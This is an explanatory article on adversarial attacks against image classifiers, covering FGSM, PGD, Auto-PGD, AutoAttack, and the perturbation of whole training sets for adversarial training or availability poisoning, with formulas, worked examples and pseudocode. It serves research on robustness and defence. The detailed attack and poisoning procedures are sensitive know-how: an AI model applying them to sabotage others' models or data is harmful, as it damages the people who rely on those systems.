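# Training image models on data perturbed by multi-step gradient attacks

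## What is an adversarial perturbation, and why put one in training data?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually an image, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The change is usually too slight for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows a photograph of a panda before and after such a change. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the network under attack labels the second one a gibbon.

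Most research on these perturbations deals with models that have finished training, but researchers can also train a new model on the perturbed images. The result depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether the perturbations stay fixed during training and which label each image has. Understanding why requires knowing what a classifier computes and what researchers mean by a "small" perturbation.

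### The classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. In a neural network, those probabilities depend on the weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

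Training lowers this loss by changing the weights while leaving the images as they are. The gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, has one number per weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, takes another batch of images, and repeats this many thousands of times.

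An attack uses the same loss the other way round. The attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, which holds one number per pixel value and shows which values to raise and which to lower in order to increase the loss. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of university lecture notes, put the two problems side by side:

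$$\text{training: } \min_\theta L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\Delta$ is the set of changes small enough to be allowed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating gradients in a network, computes both gradients, so an attacker who has the weights needs no special tools. In *Adversarial Example Generation* (2018), Inkawhich's tutorial for the PyTorch software library, the attack takes three lines of code once the gradient has been computed.

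The attack above is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$, called the target label, and lowers $L(\theta, x + \delta, t)$ instead, which pushes the network's prediction towards $t$. Both kinds of attack can take one large gradient step or many small ones. The standard multi-step method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

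### How small is small?

A digital colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Programs commonly divide these by 255 before passing them to a network, which is why researchers write limits on perturbations as fractions. A limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ means that no value may change by more than 8 on the original scale, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may only become 0 to 11, because the result must still be a valid image.

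*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes 8/255 as standard practice for the two main image collections in this field. Some papers leave out the division by 255. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) states every budget in pixel levels, so its $\varepsilon = 8$ is the same limit. Budgets for handwritten digits are much larger. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, roughly 64 levels, and argued that people can still read the digits because each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink".

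A limit on the largest change to any single value is an ℓ∞ (pronounced "L-infinity") budget. The other common kind, ℓ2, limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

In an image with only four values, one perturbation might change them by +8, −8, +8 and +8 levels. Its ℓ∞ size is 8 and its ℓ2 size is $\sqrt{4 \times 64} = 16$. Another perturbation might change only the first value, by +16, which makes both its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes 16. Both perturbations fit within an ℓ2 budget of 16, but only the first fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 8. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can change every value by the full amount at once. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined change to the whole image, which the attacker can spread across many values or concentrate in a few.

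If every value in an image changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 size of the change grows with the image, while the ℓ∞ size stays the same. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If all of them move by 8/255, the ℓ2 size is $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger photographs, the same ℓ∞ change has an ℓ2 size of about 12. An ℓ2 size is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

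Both budgets approximate "looks the same to a person", but not very well. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by far more than 8 levels, yet people would still see the same picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked with ℓ∞ and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later research. Researchers have mostly kept these budgets, presumably because they are easy to state and enforce.

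Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain how changes of only 3% of the range can change a network's answer. Suppose the input has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$. The attacker raises each value by $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ where the weight is negative. Every change pushes the output the same way, so the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$. With $n = 3072$, $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that is about 0.96. With random noise of the same size, where each value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ with equal chance, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.02, some 55 times smaller (the ratio is roughly $\sqrt{n}$). Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs come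 close because their builders choose nearly linear parts to make training easier.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and transfer

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a model gets 9,400 of 10,000 test images right, and still gets 4,700 right after an attack with a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 94%, and its robust accuracy for that attack and budget is 47%. Inkawhich's tutorial counts an image that the model already got wrong as a failure and skips the attack on it.

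A robust accuracy figure depends on the attack used to measure it. An attack searches for a harmful perturbation and may miss one that exists, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues raised this complaint about earlier work, saying that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst case. It is safest to treat a published robust accuracy as an upper limit, since a better attack may later reduce it.

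The attacks described so far are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have them but can often still succeed because of transfer, which means that a perturbation computed on one model frequently fools another. The attacker trains a substitute network, uses its gradients to perturb images, and shows those images to the target. The two networks can differ in design and even in training images. Transfer is somewhat surprising, because networks that start from different random weights end up with quite different weights and might be expected to make different errors.

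### Attacking a finished model and altering its training data

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the images given to a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, which harms the model through the weights it learns. The US standards agency NIST lists the two as separate classes in its guide to attacks on machine learning. Some poisoners want the model to get one particular test image wrong, or plant a hidden trigger for later use. Others try to lower the model's overall accuracy, which is called availability poisoning.

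Evasion attacks are scored by robust accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on perturbed test images. Availability poisoning leaves the test images unperturbed and succeeds if clean accuracy falls. Unlike a white-box attacker, the poisoner cannot take gradients from the target model, because that model does not exist yet. In the set-up of Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner also does not know the victim's network design, starting weights or training routine. The poisoner therefore has to compute gradients on another network, the crafting model, and the perturbations must still affect the network that the victim trains later, which is a demanding form of transfer.

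Perturbed training images are not always hostile, though. In adversarial training, the owner of the model perturbs the images on purpose, as a defence.

### The two image collections

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The images are divided equally among ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), so guessing scores 10%. A model that scores 10% has learned nothing useful for the test, and one that scores well below 10% must be making systematic errors, because guessing would do better.

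ImageNet is larger in every respect. The full collection has over 14 million images, but in this literature the name nearly always means the subset used in an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes for the version used since 2012, so random guessing is 0.1% accurate. The contest organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers report accuracy on a separate set of 50,000 validation images. Some classes are very similar, including 120 dog breeds. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues found such mistakes uninteresting, so they also built an attack that targets the class the network considers least likely.

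Early papers often used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Classifying these digits is much easier than classifying photographs, and results on MNIST do not always carry over.

### A short history

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a slow optimisation routine to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and reported that the perturbed images could also fool other networks. They tried training on these images too, using MNIST and a pool of examples that they kept replacing as the network changed, but their routine was too slow to take this far. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues made such training practical by replacing the routine with a single step along the sign of the pixel gradient, which takes little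 more computation than an ordinary training step. Two papers by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio followed in 2016. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* split the single step into many small ones and tested whether the resulting images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* applied adversarial training to ImageNet, mainly with one-step attacks. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues combined attack and defence in one formula, which defines training as finding the weights that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation of an allowed size. They proposed projected gradient descent (PGD) to find that perturbation, and it has been the usual choice since.

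### Three reasons to perturb a training set

The oldest reason to train on perturbed images is to harden a model. Its owner trains it on these images with their true labels so that it will resist such perturbations from an attacker.

A second reason is to find out what models learn from. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed images towards a target label, gave them that label, and tested whether a new model could learn anything true from a dataset that looks mislabelled to any person. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these datasets, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) revisits them to separate perturbations that exploit real patterns in the data from those that do not.

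The third reason is to make the data useless to others. The holder of the images perturbs them before release so that anyone who trains on them gets a poor model. Fowl and colleagues give the example of a social media company that wants to keep displaying its users' photographs without supplying training data to every company that scrapes the site.

The procedures differ less than their purposes do. Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations against the model's current weights as it learns. Ilyas and colleagues, like Fowl and colleagues, perturbed each image once, against a network they had already trained, and then trained new models on the perturbed images in the ordinary way. Fowl and colleagues kept the true labels on their poisons, while Ilyas and colleagues replaced them with the target labels.

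## How does a multi-step attack build a perturbation from small steps?

Multi-step attacks repeat the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the whole perturbation from a single gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function turns every positive number into +1 and every negative number into −1, and leaves zero unchanged. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value moves up or down by 8 whether its gradient is 0.9 or 0.0001.

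Each step keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries and discards their sizes. This follows from the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with the gradient in place of the weights. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so every value can move the full distance in its more harmful direction.

This reasoning is exact for logistic regression, a linear model that separates two classes, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. At the same budget, FGSM made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of test digits.

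FGSM moves to the edge of the budget in one step, using a gradient that describes the loss only near the original image. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved a classifier's accuracy with a budget of 2 levels, but that raising the budget to 32 levels barely lowered it further. Accuracy fell to almost zero at 128 levels, where people could not recognise the images either.

### From one step to many

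The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues proposed, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, does the same from a random starting point. Both use this update, where $t$ counts the steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left[\,x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\right]$$

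The word "descent" is a little confusing because the attack raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as descent on the negative of the loss, which is equivalent.

Each step begins by computing the gradient at the current image $x^{(t)}$. The gradient's sign at each pixel value determines which way that value moves, and the step size $\alpha$ determines how far. With $\alpha = 2$, a value of 120 becomes 122 or 118.

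The projection $\Pi$ then maps the result to the nearest permitted image. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original so that the difference is exactly $\varepsilon$. If the original value is 120 and the budget is 8, then 129 becomes 128. The projection always measures from the original image. If it measured from the previous step, the perturbation could keep growing.

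A second clip keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues combine both clips in one formula. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, takes the step, clips the perturbation to the budget, adds it back to the original image and then clips the pixel values to their valid range.

A random start adds a random change between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each value in the image before the first step. The basic iterative method starts from the original image instead. CleverHans uses the same code for both attacks, with a switch that turns the random start on or off.

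PGD is still common. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) call it the most widely used way to find the worst perturbation during adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used it to attack LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, which answer questions about pictures.

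### A worked example with two pixels

Consider an image with only two pixel values. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to them, with a budget of 8 levels for each, and suppose the loss is

$$L = 3a + b(a - 1)$$

The gradient is $(3 + b,\; a - 1)$, so the best direction for $b$ depends on $a$. Raising $b$ lowers the loss when $a$ is below 1 and raises it when $a$ is above 1.

At the starting point (0, 0), the loss is 0 and the gradient is (3, −1), so a single step of size 8 goes to (8, −8). The loss falls to −32 there, whereas a linear loss would have risen to 32. The attack has therefore made the image easier for the network.

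Seven steps of size 2 do much better:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point before projection | Point after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 12 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | 28 |
| 4 | (5, 5) | (8, 4) | (8, 4) | 52 |
| 5 | (7, 7) | (10, 6) | (8, 6) | 66 |
| 6 | (9, 7) | (10, 8) | (8, 8) | 80 |
| 7 | (11, 7) | (10, 10) | (8, 8) | 80 |

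The first step moves $b$ the wrong way, as the large step did, but only by 2. By then $a$ has passed 1 and the gradient for $b$ has changed sign, so the second step reverses that move. Projection first has an effect at step 5, where it holds $a$ at 8 while $b$ keeps rising. At step 7 it cancels the whole move, because both values are already at the limit.

The best permitted point is (8, 8), but the example has a second local maximum at (−8, −8), where the loss is 48. A local maximum is a point where every small permitted move lowers the loss. An attack that starts at (−4, −6) moves to (−8, −8) and stays there. With very small steps, about 38% of random starting points lead to (−8, −8) and the rest lead to (8, 8), so attackers often run PGD several times from different random points and keep the best result.

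### Step size, number of steps and budget

The steps have to be large enough, or numerous enough, to reach the edge of the budget. In the two-pixel example, seven steps of size 1 only reach (7, 4), where the loss is 45. Eight steps would reach the edge in a straight line, but the attack needs eleven to reach (8, 8) because $b$ first moves in the wrong direction.

Once the attack can reach the edge of the permitted range, extra steps refine the direction of the perturbation without enlarging that range. If the budget is 8, no pixel value can be more than 8 levels from its original, even after a thousand steps. Each extra step requires computing a new gradient, which adds up over a whole training set.

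Published settings leave some slack:

| Setting | Budget ε | Step size α | Steps | α × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 8 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| CleverHans defaults | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

The budgets of 8 are in pixel levels, and those of 0.3 are on the 0-to-1 scale. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps by a rule of thumb, the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$. They considered this enough to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable.

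With a random start, a value that begins at $-\varepsilon$ has to travel $2\varepsilon$ to reach the opposite edge, which is 0.6 in the MNIST setting and 16 levels in the CIFAR-10 setting. Neither attack can move a value that far, so about a third of the MNIST values and an eighth of the CIFAR-10 values start too far away to reach a given edge. This probably matters less than it sounds. Mądry and colleagues tried other settings on CIFAR-10, including a 20-step attack that did somewhat more damage than the 7-step one, and reported no significant gain beyond that.

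In one MNIST experiment, a network trained to resist PGD had 93.2% accuracy against a single 40-step run and 91.8% against a single 100-step run. With twenty restarts, accuracy fell to 90.4% for the 40-step attack and 89.3% for the 100-step attack. Restarting the 40-step attack therefore reduced accuracy more than lengthening it to 100 steps, but it also took far more computation (800 steps in total, compared with 100).

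### Aiming at a target label

A targeted attack changes two things in the update. It uses the target label in place of the true one, and it subtracts the step, because it now has to lower the loss:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left[\,x^{(t)} - \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y_{\text{target}})\big)\right]$$

A targeted attack needs both the minus sign and the target label. Using a plus sign with the target label would push the image away from the target class, and using a minus sign with the true label would make the image easier to classify correctly.

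Kurakin and colleagues used this update in their least-likely-class attack on ImageNet. Forcing a specific wrong class is in a sense harder than causing any error, since every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. Even so, their attack caused most images to be misclassified at fairly small perturbation budgets. Aiming at one distant class apparently gives the attack a more useful direction than moving away from the true class, at least with a thousand classes.

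### The ℓ2 version

Under an ℓ2 budget, a change to one pixel value leaves less for the others. It then makes sense to concentrate on the values with the largest gradients, so the attack keeps the gradient's proportions and only fixes its length:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left[\,x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\|_2}\right]$$

In the two-pixel example, the first gradient is (3, −1), with length $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. A step of ℓ2 length 2 goes to about (1.90, −0.63), whereas the sign step went to (2, −2). Dividing the gradient by its length also makes $\alpha$ the ℓ2 length of the step. The raw gradient can be thousands of times smaller on one image than on another, so the same multiple of it might hardly move one image and push the other far outside the budget.

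The projection also changes. If the perturbation's length exceeds the budget, the attack shrinks all of it by the same factor. With a budget of 10, a perturbation of (9, 12), whose length is 15, becomes (6, 8). Clipping to the valid pixel range afterwards can't break the budget, because it only moves values closer to their originals. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey, covers the one-step form of this attack under the name "Fast Gradient L2".

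### What 100,000 restarts found

The loss of a real network is much more complicated than $3a + b(a-1)$, so an attack that follows gradients could stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how often this happens in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They took individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the ℓ∞ budget around each one, and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

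The runs ended in many different places, about as far apart as randomly chosen points within the budget, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, two random points are typically about 1.4 apart in ℓ2 distance, not much less than 1.74, the length of the largest permitted perturbation. For each image, however, the final loss values were close together, with no extreme outliers. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points, but it stayed well above its value at a random point.

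Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image. This also happens at (−8, −8) in the two-pixel example, where both values have moved down although the first gradient, (3, −1), shows that raising $a$ increases the loss faster than lowering $b$. A single step along the first gradient would not reach such a point.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that a network that resists PGD should also resist every other attack that relies only on the gradient of the loss (a first-order attack). If 100,000 runs all reach about the same loss, other first-order attacks will probably not find much higher maxima either. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist, but argued that these would be hard to find with gradients. They compared this to cryptography, where cryptographers accept a code that no attacker could break in a reasonable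 time.

The study is good evidence that PGD gives consistent results on these networks, but weaker evidence that the results are close to the true maximum, because every run used the same loss and the same kind of gradient. On another network with misleading gradients, all 100,000 runs might reach similar losses that are far too low.

### When the gradient misleads the attack

This problem turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that all claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, even though harmful perturbations still existed. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the perturbation limits the defenders had set.

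Some of these defences include an operation with no usable gradient. Rounding, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences by running the image through the defence as usual but substituting a smooth approximation of the operation when computing the gradient. If the defence only cleans up the image slightly, the approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

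Other defences add randomness to the image or the network. A gradient from one random draw may not work for the next, so the attack averages gradients over many draws. A few defences run a long chain of calculations before classifying the image, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back through the chain. For these defences, the attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the chain.

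Athalye and colleagues also listed results that a working attack should produce. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. A much larger budget should produce many more errors, and an attack with no limit should always succeed, since it can replace the entire image. Random guessing should not find harmful perturbations that the gradient attack missed. If any of these conditions fails, the attack has probably missed harmful perturbations that exist. Mądry and colleagues had already run all of these checks on their adversarial training, which was one of the two defences that did not rely on useless gradients.

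A gradient can also disappear through ordinary rounding in the computer, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain. A network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

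$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident in the correct class, $p_y$ is nearly 1 and every other $p_i$ is nearly 0, so the gradient is nearly 0 too. Suppose the correct logit exceeds all the others by 110. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which is too small for the number format that most networks use, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and so is its sign, so PGD doesn't move.

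Dividing all the logits by 10 would bring the gradient back without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. PGD did little damage to the original network, which looked robust because its logits were large, but did far more after the rescaling.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein also criticised PGD's fixed step size. The attack's results depend heavily on the step size, and the best choice differs between networks. Adding steps does not make up for a bad choice, because the loss usually levels off after a few steps.

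In the two-pixel example, an attack with a fixed step size can fail badly. With a step size of 8, the attack goes from (0, 0) to (8, −8). The gradient there is (−5, 7), so the next step returns to (0, 0), and the attack alternates between the two points forever. With a step size of 4, the attack also fails, alternating between (0, 0) and (4, −4), which both have a loss of 0.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move. (CleverHans, by contrast, rejects any step size above $\varepsilon$.) At fixed checkpoints the program reviews the steps since the last checkpoint and halves the step size in either of two cases:

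- fewer than 75% of the steps raised the loss;
- the best loss so far has not improved, and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint.

Whenever the attack halves the step size, it also returns to the best point it has found. In the two-pixel example, the step size halves from 8 to 4 and then to 2, which is small enough to reach (8, 8) from (0, 0).

In a 100-step run, Auto-PGD's checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first period lets the attack explore widely, and the shorter later ones let it settle into the best region. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, combining 75% of each newly computed step with 25% of the previous move to smooth out sudden reversals. The user only has to choose the total number of steps.

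To deal with vanishing gradients, Croce and Hein designed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 12 and the next two classes have 8 and 2, the DLR loss is $-(12 - 8)/(12 - 2) = -0.4$. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives $-40/100$, which is the same value, so a network can't weaken the attack just by scaling up its logits. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has a larger logit than the correct one.

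The new loss seems to have mattered more than the new step rule. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. With the DLR loss, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by about 4 to 5 percentage points, while changing the step rule lowered it by about 1 or 2. The new step rule also removes the need to search for a good step size for each new network.

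### AutoAttack

Even a well-tuned gradient attack fails on some networks, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, untargeted, for 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss**, for 100 steps towards each of nine target labels.
- **FAB**, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, again with nine target labels.
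- **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and may query the network up to 5,000 times per image.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet. Limiting the number of targets keeps the amount of computation the same however many classes the network has.

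An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right and all four attacks fail on it. The combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. For one CIFAR-10 network with abrupt jumps in its output, FAB found no adversarial examples, while the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 40% and 32%. Square Attack alone reduced it to 20%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

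AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, which prevents researchers from testing their own defence with a badly tuned attack, even unintentionally. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 non-random defences. Networks with random components need a modified version that averages over repeated runs. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds the worst perturbation.

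The conjecture that PGD represents all first-order attacks holds up fairly well on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, where AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by only 3 points. On their MNIST network, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy by about 2 points more than either version of Auto-PGD did. By the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, this is a warning sign, but it is a mild one because Auto-PGD ran without restarts, and restarts had already made a difference of nearly 3 points on MNIST.

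## How is a whole training set perturbed, and what does it cost?

An attack on one image takes a few gradient computations, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and a model goes through them dozens of times, so the total computation depends on when the attack runs. It can run once per image before training begins, which produces a fixed perturbed set, or every time the model uses an image, which refreshes the perturbations.

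### Two procedures

For a fixed set, the gradients come from a crafting model:

```
train a crafting model on the original images, then freeze it
for each image x with true label y:
    t = a random class, or a fixed permutation of y   # targeted attacks only
    δ = PGD(crafting model, x, away from y OR towards t)
    store (x + δ, y) OR (x + δ, t)                    # label for later training
train any number of new models on the stored pairs
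```

Adversarial training computes the attack's gradients from the model being trained, so it needs no separate crafting model. It processes the data in minibatches, which are small groups of images (often 128). One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

```
start with random weights θ
for each epoch:
    for each minibatch of images x with true labels y:
        crop and flip x at random
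        δ = PGD(model with current weights θ, x, away from y)
        update θ to lower the loss on (x + δ, y)
        discard δ
```

In adversarial training, the program discards each perturbation because the weight update makes it outdated. A fixed set of perturbed images doesn't change as the new model learns. Fowl and colleagues point out that a model trained on a fixed set only has to fit those exact images, whereas adversarial training pushes the model to classify correctly everywhere within the budget around each image.

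Mądry and colleagues began every attack from a new random point. They saw no benefit in several restarts per minibatch, since each image would get a new starting point in the next epoch.

Perturbing a fixed set is easy to divide among machines, because each image's perturbation is independent of the others. Fowl and colleagues processed ImageNet in batches of 25,000 to save memory, which didn't affect the result. A company could also perturb new photographs as its users upload them. Refreshing perturbations during training has to be done one minibatch at a time, because each attack uses the weights as updated on the previous minibatch.

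### Which label goes where

A label matters at two points: the attack needs one to push away from or towards, and the later training needs one to learn. The main experiments combine them as follows:

| Experiment | Direction of the attack | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, refreshed | away from the true label | true |
| Fowl and colleagues, untargeted | away from the true label | true |
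| Fowl and colleagues, class-targeted | towards a fixed permutation | true |
| Ilyas and colleagues, random | towards a random class | target |
| Ilyas and colleagues, deterministic | towards a fixed permutation | target |

Adversarial training and the untargeted poisons of Fowl and colleagues use labels in the same way, but only adversarial training changes the perturbations as the model learns. It produces a model that resists attack, while training on the poisons produces one that fails on ordinary images.

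A fixed permutation sends every image of a class to the same wrong class, so what a person sees in an image fully determines its new label. Fowl and colleagues moved each class three places along the list, so that cats became frogs and frogs became trucks. Ilyas and colleagues moved each class one place, so that cats became deer. Their random version draws each target from all the classes, including the true one, so about 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images should have their own label as the target. What a person sees in an image then gives almost no information about its new label.

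In an untargeted attack, the gradient determines which wrong class an image is pushed toward. Fowl and colleagues found that on ImageNet, such attacks can push images into a fairly small number of classes. The strength of untargeted poisons also depended on the attack's starting point, so the published figures come from one of the better sets. Class-targeted poisons were more stable.

### Augmentation, rounding and the crafting model

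Training programs usually augment their data by randomly cropping or flipping images to add variety. Adversarial training attacks each image after augmentation, so the perturbation is computed for the exact pixels the network receives. With a fixed set, the stored perturbation is computed for the original image before augmentation, and later crops and flips transform it along with the image.

Augmenting images during training might weaken a perturbation that depends on exact alignment. Fowl and colleagues therefore augmented the image inside the attack as well, and carried each gradient back through the crop or flip to the stored pixels. For one variant of the attack, five networks trained on the poisons were only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points less accurate on clean images when the attack included augmentation. Ilyas and colleagues decided by trial whether to use augmentation for each of their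 sets, and used it for the random CIFAR-10 set but not for the permuted one.

Saving the images can also require rounding, because PGD works with fractional pixel values and an ordinary image file stores whole numbers. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, rounding is harmless, because a value within 8 levels of its original whole number stays within 8 after rounding. If PGD starts from the original image and moves in steps of 2 levels, the values are already whole numbers.

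The ℓ2 perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues are easier to damage. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each one by about 2.3 levels. Rounding shifts each value by up to half a level, typically about 0.3. Over the whole image, these errors have an ℓ2 length of roughly 0.06, an eighth of the budget. They are close to random, so they probably weaken the attack very little. JPEG compression changes pixel values less predictably, so a lossless format such as PNG is safer.

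Storing fractions avoids the problem but takes four times the space at the usual 32 bits per value. CIFAR-10 takes 614 megabytes instead of 154, and ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels takes about 770 gigabytes instead of 193, before compression. Refreshed perturbations stay in the computer's memory, so they need no rounding or disk space.

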